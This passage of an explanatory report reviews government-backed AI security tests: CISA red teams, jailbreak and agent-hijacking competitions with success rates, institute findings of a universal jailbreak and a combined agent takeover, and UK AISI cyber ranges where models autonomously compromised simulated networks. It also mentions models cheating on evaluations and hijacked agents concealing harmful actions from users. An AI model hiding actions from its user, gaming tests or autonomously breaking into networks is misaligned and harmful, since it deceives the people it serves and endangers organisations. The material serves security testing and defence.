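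- Divided responsibility. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that bureaucracy and decentralised teams hindered the defenders of a federal agency, where the red team went unnoticed for five months. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, lists operational silos among the main lessons of the 2026 assessments.

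- Known flaws that stay open. The same federal agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch after the red team told it which machine was vulnerable.

The 2024 organisation is the clearest example of the last problem. Before CISA arrived, its security team had warned management about outdated software on a web server, and management had accepted the risk. The team then invited outsiders to report flaws, and one of them broke in through that software. The break-in persuaded management to support a protective filter, but someone set it only to monitor attacks, not to block them.

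CISA's recommendations could have gone the same way. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* advises the organisation on what to change but reports no later check on whether it made the changes. A second visit would not need another three months, because the red team could retrace its original route, as it did with the disabled alert. CISA could then report which steps still worked.

The recurring findings suggest that publishing lessons from one organisation is not enough to fix the others. Readers of the 2024 report would have known to look for plain-text passwords, but two years later CISA's team used them against two more organisations. The findings do not prove that organisations ignore their own reports, since each assessment had a different target. It is also hard to tell how common these weaknesses are, because organisations volunteer for assessments and CISA publishes only a few.

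### The AI tabletop exercises

On 13 June 2024 CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, organised the four-hour exercise, which more than 50 AI experts attended at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the companies, and the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department among the government participants.

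The participants talked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported at the time that CISA had not disclosed the details, but the agency later published the scenario on its website.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives for the two exercises. The organisers wanted to explore what information participants could share about an incident, examine how companies would respond to a multi-stage attack, and find weaknesses in industry and government response plans. They also wanted to learn what each side, including international participants, needed from the others to work together.

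The lessons were to go into an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how companies and governments should cooperate when an AI system is attacked. CISA planned to publish it by the end of 2024. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own systems tested a draft of the playbook.

A draft makes a tabletop exercise more demanding because the facilitator can ask a company's representative to follow its instructions and say whom she would call, what she would be allowed to tell them, and who would have to approve the disclosure. If the lawyer who must approve it isn't in the room, the organisers have found a gap. Without a draft, participants can simply agree that they would "share information quickly".

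There is little public evidence of what the exercises achieved. Clayton Romans of the JCDC told Axios that the first one helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. That is a useful result, since much of the trouble in 1997 came from nobody knowing who was in charge. But his account is the organiser's own, and the companies' statements in CISA's press release are mostly praise. CISA's page on the series lists the objectives but not which response plans failed or how long a decision took. Contact lists also go out of date as people change jobs, so they need regular testing even if the threats stay the same.

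### What each format can find

| | Red-team assessment | AI tabletop exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One organisation's real network | A discussion among many organisations |
| Length | About three months in the 2024 report | Four hours for the first exercise |
| How defenders learn of the attack | They have to notice it | The scenario tells them |
| What it tests | Detection, containment and technical defences | Contacts, information sharing and decisions |
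| Main blind spot | Decisions too disruptive to carry out in a test | Whether anyone would notice the attack |

Organisation A might have done quite well in a discussion. Its staff could have described sensible steps to take after an intrusion, and no one would have discovered that alerts were being missed among thousands of others. But a facilitator could have found out in an afternoon, without a three-month break-in, that its analysts had no written procedure for escalating an alert.

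An organiser could combine the two by building a tabletop exercise from the records of a red-team assessment. Managers at the 2024 organisation, for example, could see the alerts their staff received about the central management server and decide whether to shut it down, with the same incomplete information and a time limit. The trusted agents spared them that decision during the assessment.

### The missing frontier model

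None of CISA's published accounts of these exercises describes a frontier model as the attacker. The tools listed in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* are commercial software for controlling compromised machines, public search services and rented cloud servers. The news reports on the 2026 assessments don't mention an AI model either, although someone on the team could have used one for part of the work. In the tabletop exercises, the AI system was the target. Romans told Axios that hackers could use AI to speed up attacks and run more of them, but a tabletop discussion cannot measure the size of either effect.

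The assessments still give a baseline for such a test, which UK AISI's simulated networks cannot do when they have no SOC. In the 2024 report, the human red team needed about two weeks to take over the Windows network. If a model did the same work a hundred times faster, it would take about three and a half hours. The water utility's SOC isolated each workstation within 20 minutes, so it would still have time to stop the model. The organisation in the 2024 report declared an incident a week after taking the website offline, which would be too late.

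The hundredfold figure is invented, and a faster attacker might also attack many machines at once or be easier to detect. CISA could measure the actual figure by running two similar assessments, one with a frontier model and one without, and recording the same times in each.

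## Government-backed exercises against model safeguards

Besides CISA's tests of defenders, governments have backed three kinds of exercise against the safeguards of AI models. In October 2024, a few dozen people attacked four AI systems at a conference in Virginia. Since 2025, the security company Gray Swan has run public competitions with cash prizes. OpenAI and Anthropic have let UK AISI and CAISI test their safeguards in private, giving them far more information than an ordinary attacker would have.

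Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its rules, for instance by helping with a cyberattack. In an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, an outsider attacks the user by hiding instructions in a document. The user's AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending email or running code) reads the document and follows the instructions. The outsider can then use the agent and whatever files and accounts it can reach.

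### The qualifying round and the CAMLIS exercise

In August 2024, Axios reported that NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence were looking for people to find flaws in AI office software (*Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*, 2024). Companies could offer their products as targets. The organisers describe the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter an online qualifying round, and 457 people enrolled.

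The qualifying round was part of a pilot for ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme that studies how AI applications behave when people use them. Entrants tried to make a television guide reveal plot spoilers, a meal planner suggest food that the user could not eat, and a travel assistant state falsehoods. NIST (2025) explains that the spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, the meals for risks such as harmful bias, and the travel errors for confident misinformation. These substitutes let the organisers recruit strangers without asking them to extract anything harmful. But the results are weak evidence about cyber safeguards, because developers train models to refuse help with attacks and have little reason to train them to withhold plot spoilers.

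NIST's assessors found even spoilers hard to judge. They labelled 508 conversations from the red team and from two gentler kinds of test. Asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15% of the answers). An application could also break the rules by withholding information it was supposed to give, so a model that refused everything would have failed too. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* warns that the programme is not designed for oversight or certification.

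The organisers drew the red team for the second round from the 30 highest scorers. The round took place in October at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that around 40 people took part over two days. One participant, who has a humanities PhD, writes in *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College blog, that ordinary language was often enough to get around the safeguards.

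The red team tested Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. The team split into two groups and tried to produce harmful outputs in six risk categories from AI 600-1, NIST's framework for the risks of generative AI. It also assessed whether the framework was useful for red-teaming.

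According to The Decoder, the participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Some systems gave out personal data, advice on joining terrorist groups, or guidance for cyberattacks. Participants also found some of the framework's categories too vague to apply.

The number 139 is difficult to interpret. Kennedy and colleagues do not give it, and The Decoder does not report how many attempts the red team made, how serious the failures were or how many of them concerned cyberattacks. If the categories were vague, the total also depended on the judgment of the people counting.

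### The public competitions on AI agents

In Gray Swan's first large competition on agents, from 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways, and about 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Success rates ranged from 1.47% for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for a version of Llama. UK AISI helped pay for the competition, calibrated the automated judging and reviewed disputed cases by hand. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was a co-judge. Participants shared $171,800 in prizes, and the ten best also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI.

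A later competition, with a $40,000 prize pool, focused on agent hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios.

In each scenario, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The participant could write text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a message or a code comment. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and then hide it from its user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action, and a second automated judge scored the agent's final message out of ten for concealment and sometimes for other criteria. Participants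 did not know which model they were attacking.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Agents using tools such as email or shopping software were the most vulnerable on average (4.8%), and coding agents the least (2.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's resistance to attack depends more on how its developer trains it than on its general ability.

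Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all helped to design the test, which could have favoured their models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well, but Amazon's Nova models were among the more vulnerable. Participants also did not see the models' names, which kept them from going easy on a favourite.

The success rates of the two competitions are not comparable, because the tasks, the models and the definition of success all changed. Gray Swan has continued with new rounds, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeating a fixed set of old scenarios in every round with the newest models would show whether safeguards were improving.

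### What the success rates mean

Even a 0.5% success rate leaves a risk, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of getting through in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. At 8.5%, an attacker would need only 27 attempts for a 91% chance.

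Claude Opus 4.5 did better than this formula predicts. It faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. At a uniform success rate of 0.5%, participants should have broken it in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Either some scenarios were much easier than others or participants concentrated on a few of them. A buyer would therefore want the attack success rate for the job the agent will do. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer through the screen, about twice its overall rate.

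Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. Participants did have an advantage over real attackers, because they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers would have to guess. But the prize pool averaged $86 per participant, and an intelligence agency could spend far more on a single attack. The organisers had also switched off most models' extended reasoning, which may affect how easily the models are fooled.

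After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks transferred between models mostly in one direction. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simple tricks are enough for weaker models. The percentages are rough because the researchers had only 44 successful attacks on Opus, but the same pattern appeared across the other models.

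One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had been busy for those three weeks, the organisers might not have found the most widely applicable weakness in the exercise. Attack success therefore depends on who enters as well as on the models.

The reruns also matter for checking a repair, because many attacks failed when the researchers tried them again on the same, unchanged model. If an attack works half the time, one failed retest is weak evidence of a repair, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

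### Standing access for the two institutes

The government institutes have been able to inspect the safeguards themselves, while participants in a competition see only how a model responds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how occasional consultations turned into continuing access to its systems at various stages of development. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic also let the institutes examine its classifiers. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the models it uses for safety monitoring.

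This access helps testers tell whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked the answer, which may not be clear from the outside. If they can test each layer separately, they can look for weaknesses in each and then try to combine them.

CAISI, working with OpenAI, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The researchers combined the flaws with a known hijacking method and could then take over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could access during that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. Sinha and colleagues found that AI and cyber red teams rarely attempted this kind of combined attack.

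At Anthropic, the institutes found prompt injections that got past Claude's protections. They also found a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different forbidden requests) that evaded the usual detection tools. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its whole safeguard architecture.

These repairs are more substantial than any reported from CAMLIS or the competitions, but the evidence comes mainly from the companies. NIST confirms that CAISI's research led to concrete security improvements at both companies, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither CyberScoop nor NIST gives the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate or tell whether next year's result is better.

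The findings are also weak evidence of whether the safeguards would stop someone who asked for help with a cyberattack. The takeover of OpenAI's agent was a cyberattack on a user, and UK AISI's work with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025 dealt with biological misuse. Cyber requests are probably harder to filter than biological ones, because a criminal and a security tester may ask for the same code, and a safeguard that blocks both will drive away legitimate customers.

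Access also depends on the developer's consent. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2026 UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic limited the model to selected US organisations because of its abilities. Later testing could still find flaws, but not in time for them to be fixed before launch. Developers have more reason to restrict access to more dangerous models, but outside testing of those models would also be more useful.

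### Choosing the attackers

| | CAMLIS exercise | Hijacking competition | Standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Top scorers from an open qualifying round | 464 members of the public | Government specialists |
| What they could see | The systems' responses | The conversation, the target action and the responses | Classifiers, monitoring models and unreleased safeguards |
| Test of success | Harmful output in one of six risk categories | Harmful action taken and, usually, concealed | A working way past the protections |
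| What the public learned | The design, and a total through the press | Success rates, scenarios and general types of attack | Summaries by the developers |

Open recruitment is good for finding people no institute would have thought to hire, such as the humanities scholar at CAMLIS. Privileged access is better for finding flaws that appear only when someone combines several layers. An organiser could combine the two approaches by holding an open competition each year, inviting the best participants to join the institutes' specialists, and giving them access to the classifiers. CAMLIS used the first half of this method, and the job interviews at UK AISI are a step towards the second.

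Success is also easier to judge in some exercises than in others. It takes little judgment to establish that an intruder has taken over someone's agent, and a program can check whether an agent sent a file. It takes much more judgment to decide whether a chatbot has encouraged an unhealthy emotional bond, one of the problems the CAMLIS participants looked for. Organisers testing cyber safeguards should be able to use concrete tests most of the time. They would still need an expert to decide whether a model's advice on an attack was any help to the attacker, since a model can comply with a forbidden request and give a useless answer.

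### The unpublished report

NIST did not publish the report on the CAMLIS exercise. The Williams College blogger, who helped write the report, notes in *unofficial publication* (2025) that this was in January 2025 and leaves readers to infer the reason. The Trump administration took office that month. According to The Decoder, several people told WIRED that the findings had been withheld to avoid conflict with the new administration. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion was the reason. Another theory was that the government now cared mainly about weapons of mass destruction.

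These accounts are largely anonymous, and NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that getting similar studies published was already very difficult under President Biden, so the change of administration may not be the whole explanation. NIST did publish the programme's report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, and it lists a manual for planning similar evaluations from September 2026.

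None of the reported reasons concerns security, although there was a good security argument for withholding the working attacks until developers had fixed the flaws. Flaws in Llama are especially hard to fix because anyone can download the model, and Meta cannot repair the copies other people are already running. But this argument applies only to the attack instructions. NIST could still have published the number of failures in each category, whether the companies had fixed them, and which parts of its own framework had proved too vague.

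The exercise helped the company representatives who attended, and the four owners could have begun repairs at once. Kennedy and colleagues have also published the design for others to copy. Firms that had built products on Llama benefited much less, as did developers of rival models who could have checked for the same weaknesses. The hijacking results suggest that some of these developers would have found weaknesses, though an attack on a language model may not work on a video generator. The government also lost out. The Decoder points out that the administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for very similar red-teaming and for changes to the same NIST framework.

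The hijacking competition shows how organisers can publish results without releasing every attack. Dziemian and colleagues released the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own measurements. All 13 models were named, whereas seven of the 22 in the spring 2025 competition stayed anonymous at their developers' request.

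A serious weakness of this arrangement is that Anthropic was the only laboratory due to receive the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, although these were the attacks most likely to work on other companies' models. In the spring 2025 competition, Gray Swan gave the full set of attacks to every laboratory that sponsored it. Developers may not want rivals to have a list of working attacks on their products. UK AISI and CAISI could address this concern by running the attacks on each developer's models themselves and telling that developer privately which ones worked.

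## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

UK AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how much of an attack a model could carry out if its safeguards did not stop it, whereas exercises on safeguards measure how hard it is to get the model's help. In 2026 the institute published results for three ranges: The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network; Cooling Tower, an industrial control system; and Zero Energy, a company network with much stronger security. In April, a model finished The Last Ones for the first time. By December, two models had finished Zero Energy in every run that was not cut short.

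### How UK AISI builds and scores a range

UK AISI started with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or machine to find hidden text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute moved on to building its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and hardly represented the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. A model could also solve every puzzle in a set and still be unable to attack a company, which would require choosing which machine to try next and remembering a password found hours earlier.

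Designers build a range by setting up a network of simulated computers. They usually plant weaknesses that form a chain, so that each successful step makes the next one possible. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps' advertisement for its own ranges, includes a message from UK AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in the institute's research on multi-step attacks. According to UK AISI, the chain begins once the attacker has initial access to the network. The ranges therefore leave out the deceptive emails that CISA's red teams often used to get in.

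The model receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and pursues it without human help. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often hundreds of times.

If the range has a planted route, testers can report both the average number of steps a model completes and the share of runs in which it reaches the end. The average is more useful for comparing weak models, since none of them finish. For strong models, the share of finished runs matters more, because an attacker who gets stuck just before the end may have gained very little. Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes half of them has not necessarily done half the work.

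Each run has a token budget. UK AISI's work with Irregular showed that larger budgets lead to more successes. In later tests, UK AISI found that raising the budget also changed how difficult a task the models could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if they had similar budgets.

Testers repeat each run because a model acts differently each time, and one lucky guess early in a run can save hours. Each run needs a fresh copy of the network, since the previous run may have changed passwords or broken a server. Even with ten runs, a small difference between two models may be due to chance.

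Designers can also estimate how long a human expert would need for the same task, which puts short puzzles and long attacks on one scale. UK AISI uses this measure to track progress on a narrow set of cyber tests, where the length of task that models can handle has been doubling every few months. The estimate depends on which expert the designers have in mind. Someone who attacks company networks for a living might need a day for a task that would take a good programmer a month.

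Cheating can also inflate a model's score, and UK AISI found it in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats if it gets the answer in a way the task does not allow, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test software instead of attacking the network. An automated scorer that only checks for the right answer would count this as a success, so somebody has to examine what the model did. The records of long runs are too large to read in full, and UK AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps testers decide which parts to read closely.

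A range with realistic machines can still have unrealistic defences. In 2025 Ghanem described ranges that would include defensive tools, but according to UK AISI's 2026 account, its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. A model could therefore try one action after another without needing to avoid detection.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

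The planted route through The Last Ones has 32 steps, of which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

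OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in May, also finished Cooling Tower.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, no finished run | No finished run |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Finished 3 of 10 runs | No finished run |
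| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 runs | No finished run |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 runs | Finished 3 of 10 runs |

Ten runs are too few to be sure that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. If it was, the improvement at each step may have been small. Suppose every step had the same independent chance *p* of success. A model would then finish all 32 steps with probability *p*³². To finish 3 runs in 10, it would need to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and to finish 6 in 10, about 98.4%. Its chance of failing at any one step would fall from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 63. Real steps are not equally hard, and models can recover from mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a slight gain in reliability can take a long attack from impossible to routine within a few months.

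The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name and came out within weeks of each other, so an organiser who publishes a result should say exactly which version was tested. Otherwise a company might rely on a result for a model that its supplier has since replaced.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network because its designers made sure that a route existed and defended it weakly. Finishing it shows that a model can find weaknesses and link them over a long attack. That is still worrying for organisations with the weaknesses that CISA's red teams repeatedly found.

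Cooling Tower covers the takeover of industrial equipment, a stage that CISA's red teams never reached. In a simulation, testers can let the attack run to the end without endangering anyone. The newer Mythos Preview's three successes do not show that it could damage a real plant, where engineers may have added mechanical safety devices and staff can switch equipment to manual control.

### How Zero Energy differs

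After The Last Ones, UK AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's offices, network administrators and research department have separate login systems, so an intruder who takes over the office system does not automatically control the other two.

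Help Net Security lists several other protections. Administrators have a workstation used only for administration, so an intruder on an ordinary office computer is less likely to find their passwords there. Internal messages between machines are signed or encrypted, which makes them harder to forge or read. Endpoint protection software runs automatically and watches each machine for malicious activity.

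The biggest difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that Zero Energy's designers planted no route to the goal and did not know whether one existed. The designers of The Last Ones had built a solution, so they knew it could be solved. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete path to the goal.

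The network has no planned route, so if every model had failed, UK AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was impossible to break into. A success is stronger evidence than one on The Last Ones, because the model cannot have succeeded by guessing what sort of weakness the testers like to plant. But there is also no fixed list of steps to count, so a model that fails near the end may look no better in the results than one that gets nowhere.

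UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to finish Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for "a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### The results for Zero Energy

UK AISI tested three OpenAI models. It ran GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before the model's release.

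| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run had failed, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, would be just as clear. Sol failed in its runs, but it might have finished with a larger budget.

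GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Judging by their medians, both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The twelve runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, which is more than four days, so UK AISI must have attacked several copies of the network at the same time. A criminal could attack several companies at once in the same way. At the median cost, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs.

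Time and cost are also the only results that still separate the two Astra models. Both reached the goal in every run, so Zero Energy can no longer show which is more likely to succeed. If a later model also finishes every run, UK AISI will learn whether it is faster or cheaper, but not how much harder a network it could break into.

A fair comparison with human attackers would need a human team to attack Zero Energy from the same starting point as the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was about 22 times faster than CISA's red team, which needed about two weeks to take over a Windows network, according to the agency's 2024 report. But the human team had to get in from outside, and its target was a real organisation where some of the staff were hunting for it.

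UK AISI gave the models their goal and no other guidance. According to its technical report, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. When a tool did not work, they repaired it or built another. They used cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network communication.

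No model had behaved this way on UK AISI's earlier ranges, and the institute takes the behaviour as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The change of range may explain part of this, since a model that can finish The Last Ones by recognising planted weaknesses has no reason to do original research there, even if it is able to. Sol's failures are better evidence that the models have changed, because Sol faced the same network.

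The results for the Astra models and Claude Mythos Preview come from different networks, which makes them hard to compare directly. Infosecurity Magazine takes them to show that the Astra models are far more capable at finding attack paths, and this may well be true. UK AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other developers' models later.

### Which way each test condition pushes the result

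Some differences between Zero Energy and a real company helped the models, and others hindered them. In this table, "overstates" means that a condition made the attack easier than it would be against a real, well-defended company.

| Test condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public version |
| No SOC and no incident response | Overstates, especially where defenders act quickly |
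| Some Windows protections off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Overstates |
| Router error | Overstates, because the models could skip part of the attack |
| Small network with no cloud services, staff or old systems | Could go either way |
| Internet off | Probably understates, because the models could not look anything up |
| Limited budget and tools, no human guide | Understates |

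Safeguards would hinder a criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra much more than a thief with a copy of the weights. The result is therefore a fair measure of the model's abilities, but it doesn't reliably show what OpenAI's customers can do with it.

The absence of defenders probably helped the models most. Nobody was watching the alerts, so the models could set off any number of them over 15 hours without being stopped. A SOC as fast as the one at the water utility that CISA tested would have had many chances to interrupt even the quickest run. A SOC that overlooked real alerts, as organisation A's did, might have made no difference.

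It is also unclear whether models that needed to hide would have worked more slowly and quietly or been detected at once. UK AISI could find out by adding a SOC, or more cheaply by ending a run after a certain number of serious alerts. The range did test endpoint protection, which was running during all 23 successful attacks and did not prevent them.

The Windows protections were off because they rely on virtualisation, the technique of running simulated computers on a physical one, and did not work well on the range's machines, which were themselves simulated. One of them, Credential Guard, shields login secrets from an intruder who has taken over a machine. How much its absence helped the models depends on whether they relied on such secrets. Because the range's updates were old, by the time UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November the models could look for at least two months' worth of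 flaws that newer updates had fixed. A well-run company would have closed most of these flaws.

The router error is harder to judge. UK AISI had intended the models to break into some outer machines before they could reach the protected services inside. The error let them reach those services directly, although they still had no passwords. Mathur reports that the institute described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". CISA's red team deliberately started the same way at the water utility. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside the network, but are weak evidence of whether they could have got inside on their own.

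The error also complicates the claim that the network had no planted route. Nobody planted the opening in the router, but neither UK AISI's own review nor the NCSC's review of the design caught it. This makes the test more realistic in one respect, because real companies' networks also contain mistakes that experts have overlooked. But it also means that Zero Energy, as built, was weaker than the design the NCSC examined. UK AISI will correct the error in the next version and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the results would show how much starting inside helps.

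UK AISI acknowledges that a network with no cloud services is unusual today, since most organisations rely on outside companies to manage logins and security. A specialist provider may defend its login system better than a company could defend its own, but cloud accounts give attackers more targets, as they did in CISA's 2026 assessments. Zero Energy also had no staff to deceive and no forgotten old servers. Both are common ways into real companies, so in this respect the models had a harder task than many criminals do.

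The limits on elicitation, by contrast, tend to make the results understate what a real attacker could do with the models. UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but a person working with GPT-6.2 Astra should do at least as well as the model alone, since they could leave it to work by itself. The institute also gave the models no internet access, a precaution that matters because agents in an earlier set of tests acted against real people and organisations. A real attacker would not face this restriction.

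These effects do not cancel out, and nobody can combine them into the probability that a model would break into a particular company. The only way to measure them is to rerun the test, changing one condition at a time. The security operations centre (SOC) should be the first condition changed, because it probably makes the largest difference and a company can change its own.

### How UK AISI and the NCSC interpret the results

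UK AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on the models' abilities. It says the new behaviour it observed suggests that these abilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". The success rate is an even better reason to think so, because when a model reaches the goal in every run, its limit is beyond what the test can measure.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. His warning is consistent with UK AISI's floor, which is a minimum for what the models can do on a network like Zero Energy with nobody defending it. Several of the test conditions made the attack easier, so the floor does not apply to attacks on real companies. The test provides no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least as often outside the laboratory.

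UK AISI itself makes a similar point. Mathur quotes it as saying that an attacker would first have to get into the network, and then avoid or outpace any security team watching it. Zero Energy had neither obstacle.

In the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh called the result a significant step up. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. He bases this on both the test and the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, so a company cannot dismiss the result just because the network was simulated. But the share of vulnerable companies could be 1% or 40%, and only tests on real networks could narrow it down.

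The NCSC also expects safeguards to provide only temporary protection. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor users or suspend accounts. Haigh cites UK AISI's finding that such models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and concludes that open models with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's will probably appear during 2027. Astra was released in mid-November, so a lag of that length would end between March and May.

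This forecast is less certain than it sounds. When UK AISI published its measurements of the gap, it warned that they were not a prediction of whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra models have since made another jump. Still, a company that plans to replace an old system over the next two years has little reason to count on the gap widening.

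Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Much of his practical advice concerns the two obstacles that Zero Energy left out. He says companies should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, to make it harder to get in, and monitor the rest continuously. According to Haigh, defenders could detect attacks by these models, but detection helps only if they respond quickly enough.

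He also tells companies to protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, rehearse their response to an incident, and disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor. He admits that none of this advice is new, but he wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, so a company that waits until the next working day to fix a vulnerability could lose control of its network overnight.

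## Tests in which AI agents reached real systems

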